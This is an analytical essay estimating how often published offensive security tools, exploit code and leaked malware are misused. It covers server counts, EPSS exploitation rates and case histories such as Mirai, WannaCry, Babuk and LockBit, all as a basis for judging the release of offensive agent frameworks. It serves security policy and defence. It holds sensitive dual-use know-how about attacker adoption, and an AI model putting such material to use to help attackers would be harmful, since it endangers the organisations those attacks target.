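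So these two tools ran about a quarter of the command servers that Recorded Future found. That fraction is a rough estimate of the share of all attacks that use them, and it needs at least two corrections.

One adjustment is to exclude servers run by authorised testers. Metasploit servers look the same in a scan whether a criminal or a penetration tester runs them, and Recorded Future thinks that many of the servers at large American hosting companies probably belonged to authorised testers. If half of the tools' 2,563 servers did, removing those 1,281 from both the tools' count and the total would cut the tools' share from 24% to less than 14%.

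The 13.5% covers only Cobalt Strike servers with their original settings, so it leaves out hidden servers. Recorded Future found another 393 by other means and assumed that it was still missing some. If the 1,441 doesn't already include those 393, there were at least 1,834 Cobalt Strike servers.

Even a perfect count of malicious servers would not show how many attackers there were. The average server stayed up for 54.8 days, so an attacker who kept one running all year would have needed six or seven. Russia's intelligence officers often set up a separate Sliver server for each victim. But several criminals can also share one server and control many victims from it.

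None of this gives the share of Cobalt Strike's or Metasploit's users who are malicious. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,441 Cobalt Strike servers belonged to 400 attackers. Those attackers would be 10% of users if the product also had 3,600 honest users, but only 1% if it had 39,600. A scan of the internet would find the same 1,000 malicious servers in both cases and would miss many of the additional honest users, who may run their servers inside a client's network or own the product without using it that month. Licence records might supply the total number of users, but a free tool has no such records.

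Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers running security-testing tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Metasploit accounted for more than 10%. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2020, including Cobalt Strike's 13.5%, which were shares of all malicious servers.

The ratio of Metasploit to Cobalt Strike servers is easier to compare across years because it does not depend on which other tools are counted. There were 78 Metasploit servers for every 100 Cobalt Strike servers in 2020, and roughly 20 in 2025. Some of that change may come from better detection of disguised Cobalt Strike servers rather than from attackers' choices. Recorded Future keeps adding tools to its scans and calls comparisons between years imperfect. It attributes the decline in Cobalt Strike's share since 2024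 partly to a slight drop in the number of servers and partly to the longer list of tools.

Cobalt Strike's share of the servers found depends on what else is counted. In a third count, Hunt.io, a company that also searches for such servers, found 1,204 running Cobalt Strike on Chinese hosting services, according to HEAL Security. These were only about 7% of the roughly 18,000 servers counted, because a single network of hijacked devices, Mozi, made up more than half of the total.

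The yearly counts are more useful for following a new tool. In late 2020 Recorded Future expected Sliver to spread, but a year later its *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* found only minimal adoption of Sliver and other newcomers. By 2024 Sliver was the fifth most common testing tool by number of servers. It lost that place in 2025 to RedGuard, whose share had grown from about 2% to 5%. AdaptixC2 entered the top twenty in 2025, at most about a year and a half after its release. An estimate that covers only a tool's first year could therefore miss most of its use, malicious or not, and for Sliver it would have found almost none.

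### The dispute over publishing offensive tools

Security professionals have argued for more than a decade about whether anyone should publish these tools. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes both positions and notes that there is little evidence for either. Critics, who mostly work in defence, object that free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters answer that published tools teach defenders how attacks work, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Litvak adds the practical benefit that defenders can search for shared code.

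The critics are right that attackers adopt published tools. Litvak's code matches prove this, and the server counts support it. The tools give unskilled attackers abilities they could not have developed, and save governments time they can spend on something else. Adoption doesn't measure how large these benefits are, because it shows only that attackers preferred the free tool to their next best option, not how much worse that option was.

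The NotPetya attack shows how uncertain the added harm can be. It spread partly by stealing passwords with code derived from Mimikatz, so one could argue that Mimikatz added some of the estimated $10 billion in damage. But Russia's military hackers could presumably have written a password collector themselves. The added harm might then be close to zero, or it might be billions of dollars if NotPetya would have spread less well with their version. We can't tell which by counting servers or code matches.

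Sliver offers slightly better evidence. Microsoft saw attackers use it alongside Cobalt Strike or in place of it, because defenders had become good at spotting Cobalt Strike. These attackers already had a working tool, so they would probably have done most of the same damage without Sliver. Sliver still added some harm, since a few of their attacks would presumably have failed with Cobalt Strike. The publisher of another command framework should likewise expect it to add a little harm per attack, across a possibly large number of attacks.

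Charging for a tool doesn't keep it away from attackers either. Cobalt Strike's maker vets its buyers, yet the product has led Recorded Future's counts for years, helped by leaked source code. Recorded Future cites research by PwC and BlackBerry in which most of the Cobalt Strike installations they could examine used cracked or trial versions. Two other closed, commercial tools, Brute Ratel C4 and Venom, have leaked onto criminal forums. But nobody knows how many more attackers would have used Cobalt Strike if it had been free from the start.

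The supporters' claim about detection can also be tested, and the results so far are mixed. In June 2020 Intezer searched for programs containing the public MemoryModule library and found many Lazarus tools that antivirus products had almost entirely missed. The shared code made this discovery possible, but it had done little to protect victims until someone wrote the right search. A proper test would compare how long malware with shared code goes undetected with the time for similar malware with private code.

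Legitimate use of these tools can make attacks harder to detect, because an attacker's traffic may pass for a routine penetration test. SecurityWeek reported that the British and American agencies, when they published ways to find Sliver, warned that its presence did not necessarily point to Russian intelligence. Defenders who find it still have to work out who put it there. Recorded Future expected state spies to leave their servers largely unchanged after researchers published how to find them, since many victims would fail to act on the information. It thought criminals with custom tools were much more likely to rebuild them.

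The data cannot test the claims about training and better defences. That would require comparing the number of break-ins at organisations that testers had examined with a given tool and at similar organisations that had gone without. Litvak told The Daily Swig that there was no hard data on the benefits. He was particularly doubtful about command frameworks and remote access tools, because they "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion". An offensive agent framework is much more like these complete kits than like a library.

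Litvak suggested that authors make their tools harder to use, since attackers avoid complicated ones, or build in odd values that defenders can search for. He did not ask them to stop publishing. Mimikatz, for instance, can forge the digital tickets that let a user into a Windows network, and by default its tickets last ten years, which no normal ticket does. A skilled attacker can change such a value, but many of the people in Litvak's study did not delete the text that gave them away. The odd values look more useful for agent frameworks, because complicated software would also put off honest users, and an attacker could ask a coding agent to simplify it.

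## How often published exploit code is used in attacks

There is a public list of software flaws that includes the ones nobody attacks, but nobody keeps a list of the offensive tools that attackers ignored. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program should prevent, such as run commands on a stranger's server. The American non-profit MITRE gives each publicly reported vulnerability a number in its list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit, often a crude one, written to show that the flaw is real. Researchers publish thousands of them a year on GitHub and in archives such as Exploit-DB.

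Published exploit code is the best-measured reference class for a framework release, because the CVE list includes vulnerabilities that attackers left alone, so they can be counted when calculating an attack rate. The main gap is that the datasets record attacks on a vulnerability but not whose code was used, and an attacker may have written their own exploit even when a public one was available. The attack rate for vulnerabilities with public code is therefore an upper limit on how often investigators saw attackers use that code.

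### The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit

Much of the evidence comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service that estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. The paper on its first version, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), covers the 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018, each followed for twelve months. Security companies recorded exploitation of 921 of them, or 3.7%.

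The third version used more sensors and a longer period. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 vulnerabilities, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022. The count includes attempts that failed or hit a machine without the flaw. The sensor data did not distinguish criminals from researchers running tests, though the team thought the researchers' share was small. The sensors also missed attacks that had no detection rule, and most of them monitored internet-facing networks, so they would seldom detect an attack on a medical device or a factory.

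Counts that require confirmed exploitation are much lower. The security company Root Evidence found 3,769 confirmed cases among 253,912 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, put the share at 1% for 2025. Google's count is lower still. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's analysts knew of 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026. By September, the CVE list had grown by more than 67,000 entries that year.

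| Source | Vulnerabilities counted | What counts as exploitation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2019 | 25,159, published 2016 to 2018 | recorded activity within 12 months | 3.7% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | 192,035, all listed to the end of 2022 | any attempt in six and a half years | 6.4% |
| Root Evidence | 253,912 | confirmed exploitation | 1.5% |
| VulnCheck | those published in 2025 | confirmed exploitation by the end of the year | about 1% |
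| Google | more than 67,000, published in 2026 | exploitation known to its analysts | about 0.2% |

The highest share is about thirty times the lowest, mostly because the sources count different things and have different data. Each rate is meaningful only with its source's definition.

The share of vulnerabilities that are exploited is also falling, though the number is rising. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck learned of 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. New CVE entries grew by 45% over the same period. The ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVE entries fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio is only a rough estimate of the share exploited, because many of the 495 vulnerabilities were published in earlier years.

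Attackers have so far used few of the vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools. Garrity traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Many of the 1,061 are recent, so the figure will probably rise.

### What changes once exploit code is public

In the 2019 study, 2,212 of the 25,159 vulnerabilities had proofs of concept in Exploit-DB, and attackers exploited 16.5% of those, or about 365. Subtracting from the study's totals leaves about 556 exploited vulnerabilities among the 22,947 without a proof of concept, or about 2.4%.

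| | Vulnerabilities | Exploited within 12 months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a proof of concept | 2,212 | about 365 | 16.5% |
| Without one | 22,947 | about 556 | 2.4% |
| All | 25,159 | 921 | 3.7% |

A vulnerability with public exploit code was about 6.8 times as likely to be exploited as one without. But only 365 of the 921 exploited vulnerabilities, about 40%, had a proof of concept in the archive.

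Older work by the security company Kenna and the research firm Cyentia found nearly the same ratio. According to TechBeacon's *Data science takes on exploits*, vulnerabilities with exploit code were seven times as likely to be exploited as those without. The rates themselves were lower. In Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, 23% of vulnerabilities had exploit code, and attackers had exploited 2% of all vulnerabilities. Combined with a ratio of seven, this implies that attackers had exploited about 6% of vulnerabilities with code and 0.8% of those without. The ratio seems to vary less between datasets than the rates do.

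The chance is even higher for weaponised exploits, which are those built into an attack tool such as Metasploit. In the 2019 study, attackers exploited 37.1% of the 283 vulnerabilities that had one. In December 2022, sensors recorded exploitation attempts against 60.5% of vulnerabilities with a Metasploit module, compared with about 4% of all vulnerabilities. But only 14.9% of the vulnerabilities attacked that month had a module. An offensive agent framework that can carry out an attack on its own is more like a Metasploit module than a proof of concept, so 16.5% may be too low a starting point for one that works well.

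VulnCheck's figures for 2025 give only an upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities with public exploit code that attackers exploited. The company tracked exploits for 10,480 of that year's vulnerabilities. It also added 884 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones, and 47.7% of these, about 422, dated from 2025. If all 422 had public code, attackers would have exploited about 4% of the year's vulnerabilities with such code by the end of 2025.

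That is a quarter of the 2019 figure, but the drop doesn't show that attackers have lost interest in published code. The 2019 study counted attacks over a year for each vulnerability, while those published in December 2025 had been public for less than a month. VulnCheck also requires stronger evidence of exploitation, and it collects code from far more places than Exploit-DB, including a lot that doesn't work.

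### How soon the attacks come

Among the vulnerabilities VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.4% of them, the first evidence of exploitation dated from the day of publication or earlier. That share was about 29% in 2025 and, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), 23.6% in 2024, so it shows no steady trend.

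The 80-day median leaves out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which have no known exploitation. Its starting date is also unreliable. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some vendors describe a flaw in a public advisory before it has a CVE entry, and that attackers sometimes start exploiting it between the two.

In the first half of 2026, about 200 vulnerabilities were known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. Several groups may start exploiting a valuable flaw at almost the same time. After a flaw in BeyondTrust's software was disclosed in February 2026, Google saw one group exploiting it within four days and five more within seven.

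Google's counts of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, have risen much faster. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which is about eight a month for 2025. Google's November 2026 report, which Otto summarises, gives 11 a month for the earlier part of 2026 and 22 in August. August's total was nearly a quarter of 2025's, though a single month could be a fluke.

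Zero-days matter to researchers deciding whether to publish exploit code because attackers found those flaws without a published proof of concept. If attackers keep finding more on their own, a larger share of the damage would happen even if researchers published nothing.

### Whether publication causes the attacks

Even if its figures were exact, the sevenfold difference would overstate the effect of publishing exploit code, because researchers and attackers both prefer flaws in widely used software, especially flaws that can be exploited remotely. In the 2019 study, attackers exploited 21.2% of vulnerabilities in Microsoft products and 0.8% of those in Google's. A researcher seeking attention and a criminal seeking victims may independently choose the same Microsoft flaw, which would then appear in the data as published code followed by an attack.

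Jacobs and colleagues' regression partly separates the two explanations. It compares vulnerabilities with and without proof-of-concept code while holding constant the vendor, several features of the flaw, whether anyone had weaponised it and how many references its CVE entry listed. Before adjustment, the odds of exploitation (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are about 8 times as high for vulnerabilities with code as for those without. After adjustment, they are about 4.5 times as high. Vulnerabilities without code have a 2.4% chance of exploitation. Multiplying their odds by 4.5 gives a chance of about 10%, compared with the 16.5% observed for vulnerabilities with code.

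Roughly half of the gap therefore remains, and it could still overstate or understate the effect of publication. The regression doesn't account for how easy a flaw is to exploit or how many vulnerable machines are online. Both attract researchers and attackers, so leaving them out makes publication look more harmful than it is. The regression does control for whether an exploit has been weaponised and how many references the CVE entry has. A proof of concept may lead somebody to weaponise the exploit, and it adds a reference to the entry, so these controls remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

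Another reason for caution is that attacks sometimes begin before researchers publish exploit code, and some write a proof of concept because of those attacks. When attackers exploit a flaw on or before the day of its CVE entry, code published afterwards cannot have started the attacks, although it may bring in more attackers. Ransomware gangs often attack without public code. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks were first discovered through zero-day exploitation, and that about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

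Attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the patched program with the earlier version. AI makes this quicker, and the automated system described in Google's November report did it continuously. Withholding a proof of concept after the patch is out therefore delays attackers less than it did in 2019.

A better test would follow the same vulnerability over time and check whether attacks jump in the days after someone publishes exploit code, beyond what the patch and news coverage had already caused. The EPSS team has daily records of exploitation that could support such a study. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the organisation behind EPSS does not share the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily do the study themselves. Until someone does it, I would treat a sevenfold increase as the upper limit of publication's effect, and publication may cause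 no increase for flaws that skilled attackers already know.

### The PHP flaws and the exploits that did not work

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released patches for two serious flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, according to Google's November report. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

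CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests in the first five days, 17 of them before the CVE entries appeared. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which draws on machines set up to attract attacks, had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts by 28 October, of which two succeeded, both from the same address.

Most of the public code worked only on test machines, experts told Greig (2026) for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Real servers usually shuffle where programs sit in memory, which makes this kind of flaw harder to exploit. VulnCheck's researchers found a way round that protection, so attackers could do the same with enough effort. The maintainers had also given large hosting companies the fixes before the public announcement. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) attributes the absence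 of mass break-ins by 30 October to these early fixes and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, but warns that many servers remained unpatched.

Non-working code can make a misuse rate look too low by inflating the denominator. An analyst who counts files on GitHub would add hundreds of "published exploits" for the two PHP flaws. Counting vulnerabilities with at least one exploit avoids most of this, but it fails when fakes appear for vulnerabilities that have no working exploit. Suppose 1,000 vulnerabilities have working public code and attackers exploit 165 of them. Fakes then appear for 3,000 others, of which attackers exploit 72, the usual 2.4%. The rate for vulnerabilities with "public code" drops from 16.5% to 5.9%, although attackers still exploit 16.5% of those with working code.

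Fakes can also inflate the numerator. A sensor records an attempt even if the code could not have worked, so under the EPSS definition attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws from the start. The US government's cybersecurity agency added both to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, two days before GreyNoise saw an attack succeed. The two errors push the rate in opposite directions, so an analyst can't correct for them just by raising or lowering it.

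The remedy is to check that the code runs against a realistic target before counting it, which takes a lot of work. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that their most common reason for rejecting a GitHub project was that it contained no exploit code. Some supposed proofs of concept are themselves malicious (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025, *SecurePoC*).

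Counts of offensive agent frameworks on GitHub have the same problem, because an AI model can produce a plausible-looking framework as easily as a plausible-looking exploit. Including projects that nobody could use would make misuse look rarer than it is. The denominator should include only frameworks that someone has run successfully, and attempted attacks should be counted separately from successful ones.

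## What followed when malware source code leaked

An exploit carries out one step of an attack, while malware can carry out most of the others. Releasing a complete offensive agent framework is therefore more like leaking malware source code than publishing a proof-of-concept exploit.

For malware, the more useful measure is the time from the leak to the first use by someone other than the original owners, often in a modified version called a derivative. Time to first known misuse means little because criminals were already using the malware before the leak.

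### Zeus and Hidden Tear

Zeus stole money from online bank accounts. In early May 2011 its full source code appeared on several underground forums, as Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) reported on 10 May. The Danish security firm CSIS compiled the code and found that it worked, according to The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011).

The first derivative, Ice IX, is older than the leak. Its author presented it to buyers in late April, according to an RSA article reposted in djtechnocrat's *New Trojan Ice IX Written Over Zeus’ Ruins* (2011). Kaspersky's *Ice IX, the first crimeware based on the leaked ZeuS sources* puts it in circulation even earlier, at the beginning of the year. This is probably because the Zeus code was already for sale. Krebs on Security's *ZeuS Source Code for Sale. Got $100,000?* (2011) described an offer in February, and CSIS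 saw the code on at least two forums in March. Criminals with money had the code before the public did, so counting Ice IX as a result of the public leak overstates the leak's effect.

Other derivatives appeared later. Citadel, which Webroot traces to the leaked code, was on sale by early 2012. ZeuS.Maple attacked customers of Canadian banks from January 2014, according to IBM. Baker, Brumaghin and colleagues found another derivative, Floki Bot, for sale on darknet markets. Zloader emerged in 2015, and Zscaler's *Technical Analysis of Zloader Updates* (2025), published fourteen years after the leak, describes two new versions. By then criminals were using Zloader to get ransomware into company networks.

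In August 2015, the Turkish security researcher Utku Sen published Hidden Tear, a teaching example of ransomware, on GitHub. SecurityWeek reported that it carried a warning that it was for education only, and that Sen had deliberately included weaknesses that would let him recover victims' files. From 15 September, criminals were spreading a derivative, Cryptear.B, through a hijacked Paraguayan website, according to Softpedia.

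Kaspersky's *Hidden tear and its spin offs* describes 24 further samples, many of which barely worked. Four of them encrypted files without storing the key anywhere. Several tried to contact a command server at example.com, a placeholder address, and three left the password on the victim's own disk. Kaspersky seldom saw the samples in real attacks. Victims could decrypt their files for free because the copycats had not fixed the bugs in Sen's code.

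Sen withdrew the code in early 2016 after malware makers blackmailed him, but copies stayed online, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware* reports that attackers still use variants. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* says the company first detected variants in July 2016, but it had already identified one, Cryptear.B, in 2015. An analyst who found only *Ransomware Recap* would have recorded a lag of eleven months between release and misuse instead of about one.

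### Mirai: many operators, one pool of devices

Mirai tried factory-set passwords to take over routers, cameras and video recorders, then used this network of hijacked devices, or botnet, to flood websites with traffic. Its author, who went by Anna-senpai, posted the source code on a hacker forum on 30 September 2016. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that the author wanted to quit because the security industry was paying too much attention. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), the author also hoped copycats would help hide the original botnet.

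*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai's scans from August 2016 to February 2017, using a block of 4.7 million internet addresses kept for detecting scans. Mirai's packets were easy to recognise because each one's sequence number, which is normally random, matched the address it was sent to. The dataset contained 116.2 billion packets with this match, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

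The packets came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because home internet connections keep changing address. So the team counted the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by late February. The count would miss any variant whose author had removed the identifying sequence number.

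To find out who controlled the devices, Antonakakis and colleagues extracted the addresses of command servers from 1,028 Mirai samples, collected from decoy devices and a malware archive. They grouped the servers into 33 clusters that shared no infrastructure with each other. There may have been fewer than 33 operators, since the team could not prove that a different one ran each cluster.

Mirai operators competed for the same devices. Once on a device, Mirai shut down competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. Operators also attacked each other directly. Researchers sorted the command servers into 93 groups by the attacks they ordered, and found that 26 of the groups had also been targets.

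This competition limited the effect of the release, because the number of infected devices did not grow as fast as the number of operators. Softpedia reported on 19 October that the number of infected devices had more than doubled since the release. Antonakakis and colleagues describe no such jump before 26 November, when variants began exploiting a flaw in home routers, so Softpedia's figure may include devices that were no longer infected. Dividing the same devices among more operators still led to attacks on more kinds of victim. The original botnet had attacked a security journalist's blog and the hosting company OVH. On 21 October a different cluster attacked Dyn, a company that directs internet users to other firms' websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Another cluster attacked a Liberian phone company 616 times. Some of this harm probably would not have happened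 without the release, because few of the new operators are likely to have had a comparable botnet already.

The operators did not need to improve the leaked code either. The cluster that attacked Dyn reached the highest daily traffic of the 33 clusters, though its samples showed no sign of development. Another cluster, whose operators kept adding passwords, ranked only 19th.

*Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples of Mirai variants. Aisuru, a botnet behind record-sized attacks in 2025, also builds on Mirai's code.

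### The Shadow Brokers exploits and WannaCry

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. These were mostly ready-to-use programs rather than source code. One of them, EternalBlue, took over Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. On 12 May ransomware called WannaCry began spreading with EternalBlue. The American and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the health service in England had to cancel some 19,000 appointments. NotPetya used the same exploit in June.

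WannaCry is an unusually good case for judging how much harm the leak added, because earlier versions existed without the leaked exploit, EternalBlue. Attackers had used those versions that year against only a few organisations. With EternalBlue, WannaCry spread from machine to machine on its own. Some of the damage might have happened without the leak, because North Korea's hackers might eventually have worked out an exploit from Microsoft's patch, but they had apparently not done so in the month between the patch and the leak.

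A count of derivatives would give WannaCry the same weight as a Hidden Tear copy with only a placeholder for its server address. WannaCry also kept infecting computers for years after the flaw it exploited was patched, and in August 2018 a variant stopped production at the chipmaker TSMC.

### Babuk and the ransomware for ESXi

Code from the ransomware group Babuk leaked twice. ForkLog reported that on 27 June 2021 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont drew attention to a leaked copy of the group's builder, a program that produces finished ransomware from a few settings. The Record's *Builder for Babuk Locker ransomware leaked online* found that the builder could make versions for Windows, network storage devices and ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. From 29 June a service that identifies ransomware for victims received sharply more Babuk cases, according to a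 BleepingComputer article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list. All the ransom notes contained the same email address for the attacker.

Babuk's full source code followed in early September. Rook seems to have been the first new family built on it. *New Rook Ransomware Feeds Off the Code of Babuk*, by Walter and Jayanand, dates Rook to 26 November. Four days later, Rook's operators claimed their first victim, a financial institution in Kazakhstan.

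The ESXi version was especially useful to attackers because encrypting one physical machine can stop dozens of servers. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* traced where this part of the code went. The researchers compiled the leaked source to get a reference copy with its function names intact. They searched for malware containing an ungrammatical status message from the Babuk code, then checked whether each match looked for files, read its instructions and encrypted data in the same way as the reference copy.

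SentinelOne identified ten families that used the leaked ESXi code, all of which emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. Trend Micro had found another, Cheerscrypt, in the spring of 2022. Either widespread use of the code began most of a year after the leak, or researchers were slow to notice it because, as SentinelOne points out, most of them focus on Windows.

Ransomware that resembles Babuk does not always come from the leaked code. One sample resembled both Babuk and the work of another gang, REvil, but REvil was using its ESXi ransomware by June 2021, before Babuk's source was public. The gangs may have hired the same developer or shared code privately. The link to the leak is also disputed for ESXiArgs, ransomware that hit more than 3,800 organisations in February 2023, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators*.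 Cisco Talos, a security research group, lists ESXiArgs as a Babuk derivative, but SentinelOne compared the programs and found little in common beyond a freely available encryption library. SentinelOne's comparison is more detailed, so those victims probably don't belong in an estimate of the leak's effects.

### Conti and LockBit

After the Conti gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published its internal chats and then its source code. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* dates the leak of the code to 2 March 2022. The researcher had password-protected the archive and meant to share the password only with trusted people, according to ITPro's *Conti source code leaked by Ukrainian researcher*. Another researcher soon cracked it, according to TechRadar's *Conti ransomware source code leaked by Ukrainian researcher*.

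By the end of the month, NB65, a hacking group opposed to the invasion, was using a modified version of Conti's ransomware against Russian organisations, according to *NB65 group targets Russia with a modified version of Conti's ransomware* (Paganini, 2022). WatchGuard counts at least 20 victims, all in Russia. NB65 had already been breaking into Russian networks, and the leaked code let it encrypt them too. The case is uncomfortable for publishers because a political group without a state's resources became more destructive within weeks.

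The builder for LockBit 3.0, the most recent version of a leading ransomware family, leaked on 21 September 2022. The Bl00dy gang was using it a week later, according to *Bl00dy ransomware gang started using leaked LockBit 3.0 builder in attacks* (Paganini, 2022). Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* describes another early case, in which the attackers called themselves the National Hazard Agency.

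Kaspersky analysed 396 LockBit samples, 312 of them made with the leaked builders, according to The Hacker News' *LockBit 3.0 Ransomware Builder* (2023). In 77 of the 396, or 19%, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders had made them. The share made by outsiders could be higher, since they could also have left the standard note in place, and most samples kept nearly all the default settings. The builder was still in use in 2025, when Allender and Sirokova (2025) showed that ransomware advertised as "Babuk Locker 2.0" was LockBit 3.0.

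### What makes a leak productive

| Leak | What became public | Later families or operators found | Latest use found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | source code | at least five named families | 2025 |
| Hidden Tear | source code | more than two dozen samples | after October 2016 |
| Mirai | source code | 33 clusters in the study period | 2025 |
| Shadow Brokers | working exploits | WannaCry, NotPetya and others | 2018 or later |
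| Babuk | builder, then source code | more than ten families | 2024 |
| Conti | source code | NB65 and many short-lived groups | 2023 |
| LockBit 3.0 | builder | at least four groups | 2025 |

Leaked code that works without further effort spreads fastest. Outsiders used both builders within about a week, but took about four weeks to use the Conti source and about twelve to use the Babuk source. The number of vulnerable targets matters as much. Mirai could infect hundreds of thousands of devices that still had factory passwords, and EternalBlue could exploit all the Windows machines whose owners had skipped an update. Criminals also get paid more easily for some crimes than for others. A ransomware victim can send bitcoin directly to the attacker, but a thief using Zeus needed accomplices to get stolen money out of the banking system.

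Leaked ransomware usually lacks a way into the victim's network. Kaspersky's *How “professional” ransomware variants boost cybercrime groups* describes breaking into an organisation and exploring it as time-consuming, if not impractical, for beginners. Offensive agent frameworks automate that work. Someone with a leaked ransomware builder and a free framework would have most of what an attack needs, so the harm from a new framework depends partly on what has already leaked.

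Like the well-known security-testing tools, these seven leaks are remembered for their consequences, and others may have led to little. Somebody posted the source code of the Paradise ransomware on a Russian-speaking forum less than two weeks before the Babuk builder appeared, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Builder for Babuk Loker ransomware leaks online*. Allan Liska, a ransomware expert at Recorded Future, did not include Paradise when he named sources of recycled code to The Record in 2023. Perhaps little came of the leak, or perhaps nobody searched for its code. If there were seven more leaks like Paradise and attackers took up only one of them, the share of leaks with a derivative would be 57% (8 of 14), not 100%.

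### New attackers or new tools for old ones

Liska's team counted more than 150 "new" ransomware groups in 2022, most of them using stolen Conti or REvil code. It found another 88 "new" variants in the first four months of 2023, also mostly recycled. These figures are a poor measure of how many people took up ransomware because of the leaks, since gangs often change their names and their members work for several at once. One small gang, Key Group, used eight different ransomware families in a little over two years, so an analyst who counted families could mistake it for eight attackers.

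Some groups that used leaked code were already established. Security Affairs reports that Bl00dy had used leaked Babuk and Conti code before it switched to LockBit's, so the LockBit leak may have added little to its attacks. Conti is a more worrying example. Its internal chats from early 2021 show that it struggled to get its own ESXi ransomware working. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and shares code with an earlier prototype that resembles Babuk. If the leak solved Conti's problem, it increased harm without increasing the number of attackers. Ransom House likewise began by stealing data without encrypting it and later used Babuk code to do both.

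There were also real newcomers, though most look weak. Cisco Talos found that several new actors using leaked code or builders demanded ransoms of between $3.50 and $4,390, whereas well-known gangs typically demand millions. RA Group was more capable. It appeared in April 2023 with ransomware built from Babuk code and had broken into four organisations by the time Cisco Talos described it. However, its members may have been experienced criminals using a new name.

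On this evidence, leaks brought in many people who did little damage, while the worst harm came from capable groups that gained something they had lacked. An estimate of the harm from an agent framework should treat the two groups separately, because even a large number of newcomers could account for only a small part of the added harm.

### How soon outsiders used the code

| Leak | Public from | First outside use found | Lag |
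|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus source | early May 2011 | Ice IX, late April 2011 or earlier | none, as it preceded the leak |
| Hidden Tear | August 2015 | Cryptear.B, 15 September 2015 | 45 days at most |
| Mirai source | 30 September 2016 | attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | 21 days at most |
| Shadow Brokers exploits | 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 28 days at most |
| Babuk builder | 27 June 2021 or earlier | surge in victims, 29 June 2021 | about 2 days |
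| Babuk source | early September 2021 | Rook, 26 November 2021 | about 12 weeks at most |
| Conti source | 2 March 2022 | NB65, end of March 2022 | about 4 weeks at most |
| LockBit builder | 21 September 2022 | Bl00dy, by 28 September 2022 | 7 days at most |

The median lag is 28 days without Zeus, or about 25 if Zeus's lag is counted as zero. Attackers took at least four months to adopt the security-testing tools with usable dates. Leaked malware spread much faster, probably because its users were already criminals.

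Six of the seven lags are upper bounds, and two cases show signs of earlier use. New Mirai clusters were already growing in mid-October, and within about ten days of the Shadow Brokers leak, scans had found another of the leaked tools on what looked like tens of thousands of computers. Using those dates instead would lower the median to about two weeks. The Babuk builder's lag of two days could be too short, because it is counted from Beaumont's announcement and the file may have been available earlier.

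Counting forgotten leaks would raise the median. If five more leaks had led to nothing, the median for all twelve would be about nine weeks.

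## What criminal service markets show about demand and limits

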